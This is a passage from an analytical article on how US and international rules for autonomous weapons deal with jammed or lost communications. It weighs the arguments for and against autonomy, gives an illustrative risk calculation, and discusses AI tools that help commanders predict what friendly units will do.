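On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Once a weapon loses its link, nobody can do either unless the corrections are built in. But the memorandum also aims to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Read literally, that favours weapons that keep working when jammed.

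Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contains "a lot more continuity" than change. The outlet adds that the safeguards will depend heavily on the details of the new directive. Those details include basic definitions because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

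The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. They would require weapons to allow supervision by operators, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, all of which are difficult without a link. The draft also calls for records of how a weapon selected its targets. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its record unless it has already sent it, so investigators would probably know least about attacks made under jamming.

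### The international talks

A growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated internationally or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service. Government experts have discussed these weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty in force deals specifically with them.

The talks have dealt with lost communications mainly through broader ideas about human control. In 2023 the experts agreed that states should, among other things, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and how long, how widely and on what scale it operates. A weapon can obey such limits without a link. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has also called for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Applied strictly, this requirement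 would rule out many attacks by weapons that have lost contact.

### Does jamming justify autonomy?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a force which needs a live link for every attack will lose to an enemy who can jam it. An article in War on the Rocks calls these weapons "increasingly critical" as American forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Ukraine's heavy drone losses partly support this argument, although jamming caused only some of them. Drones controlled through optical fibre, also used in Ukraine, are an alternative because they resist jamming and let a person choose the target, but they are unsuitable for crossing hundreds of kilometres of ocean.

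The same article argues that human judgement belongs before launch. It criticises the phrase "in the loop" because the phrase implies continuous human oversight, which even existing weapons don't have. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell after firing it, but the gunner and the commander remain responsible for where it lands.

The comparison between a drone and a shell is fair for short flights but gets weaker as flights get longer. A person walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres during a shell's one-minute flight, but 10 kilometres while a drone searches for two hours. By then, the search area may be very different from when the commander approved it.

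Critics add that links tend to fail when the situation is changing fastest, because an enemy often jams communications to support an attack. Suppose a commander checks that no civilians or friendly troops are in an area and then sends a drone to search it for 30 minutes. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Quiet period | Enemy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flights | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the drone loses its link | 5% | 80% |
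| Chance that someone enters the area within 10 minutes | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that someone enters within 30 minutes | 6% | 49% |

Across all flights, the chance that someone enters the area within 30 minutes is about 10%. Among flights that lose their link, 64% take place during an attack, and the chance is about 33%. An army that relied on the average for all flights would underestimate the risk about threefold for the flights on which nobody can intervene.

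A supporter could reply that this is a reason to tighten the limits, not to keep a person on the link. If the drone had to finish within ten minutes of the commander's check, the chance for cut-off flights would fall to about 14%, but the drone would also abandon more attacks on genuine targets. Approval to attack a warship far from shipping lanes, where civilians are unlikely to be nearby, stays valid for longer than approval to attack on a road full of refugees and retreating soldiers.

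Another objection is that DDIL could become a standing reason to remove people from decisions. Armies now plan for bad links as the normal case, so an exception for lost links could apply often. Commanders can also create the condition by ordering radio silence, and "degraded" can mean anything from no link to a slow one that could still carry a short request for approval. A rule could guard against this by requiring the weapon to try a low-bandwidth link first and by excluding radio silence ordered by its own side from the exception.

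Supporters can point to the senior reviews, which demand evidence that a weapon works against a realistic enemy. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, so outsiders have little means of judging how well those reviews work. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident so that an ally closes its bases to American forces. An enemy could easily attempt this if jamming alone made a weapon start choosing targets.

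The case for autonomy is convincing for short attacks on military equipment where few bystanders are likely, and for a drone that keeps following a target a person has already chosen. It is much weaker for long searches over populated areas, where limits tight enough to be safe might leave the weapon of little use.

### Guessing what the neighbours are doing

Software can also influence a decision without firing anything. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude most planning tools. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could bring software that recommends targets under the same rules.

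Heininger reports that at the Ivy Sting exercises, AI models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to fire. A commander who doubts a nomination can normally ask for another drone to look or call the unit nearest the target. When the link is down, the commander still formally makes the decision, but may have only the system that nominated the target to base it on.

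Madison and colleagues propose AI that would help dispersed units under DDIL anticipate each other's responses to unforeseen events. They acknowledge that this is hard with or without AI. Many of the learning methods they want to build on handle only two levels of command, while an army has at least six from platoon to corps.

Suppose battalion A has lost contact with battalion B, which planned to take a hill by noon. A's software estimates a 90% chance that B is on the hill. That may be good enough for deciding where to send a patrol, but A's plan might also depend on three other units, each with a 90% chance of being where the software predicts. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four units are in place is only 66%. But an enemy attack may disrupt several units at once, so the errors will tend to occur together.

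Two battalions, A and B, can also make mistakes when each relies on predictions of what the other will do. If a third battalion is in trouble, A's software may predict that B will help while B's software predicts that A will, so neither goes. The commander's stated intent can prevent this without any software, for example by making B responsible for helping whenever A and B are out of contact.

Madison and colleagues suggest that software could identify which information would most reduce the uncertainty, so that a unit knows what to send or look for. For battalion A, that information might come from a single drone flight over the hill or a brief message from B saying "on plan". The display should also separate the last confirmed report from the prediction. If A can get neither the flight nor the message, it needs a plan that works whether the hill is empty or the enemy holds it.
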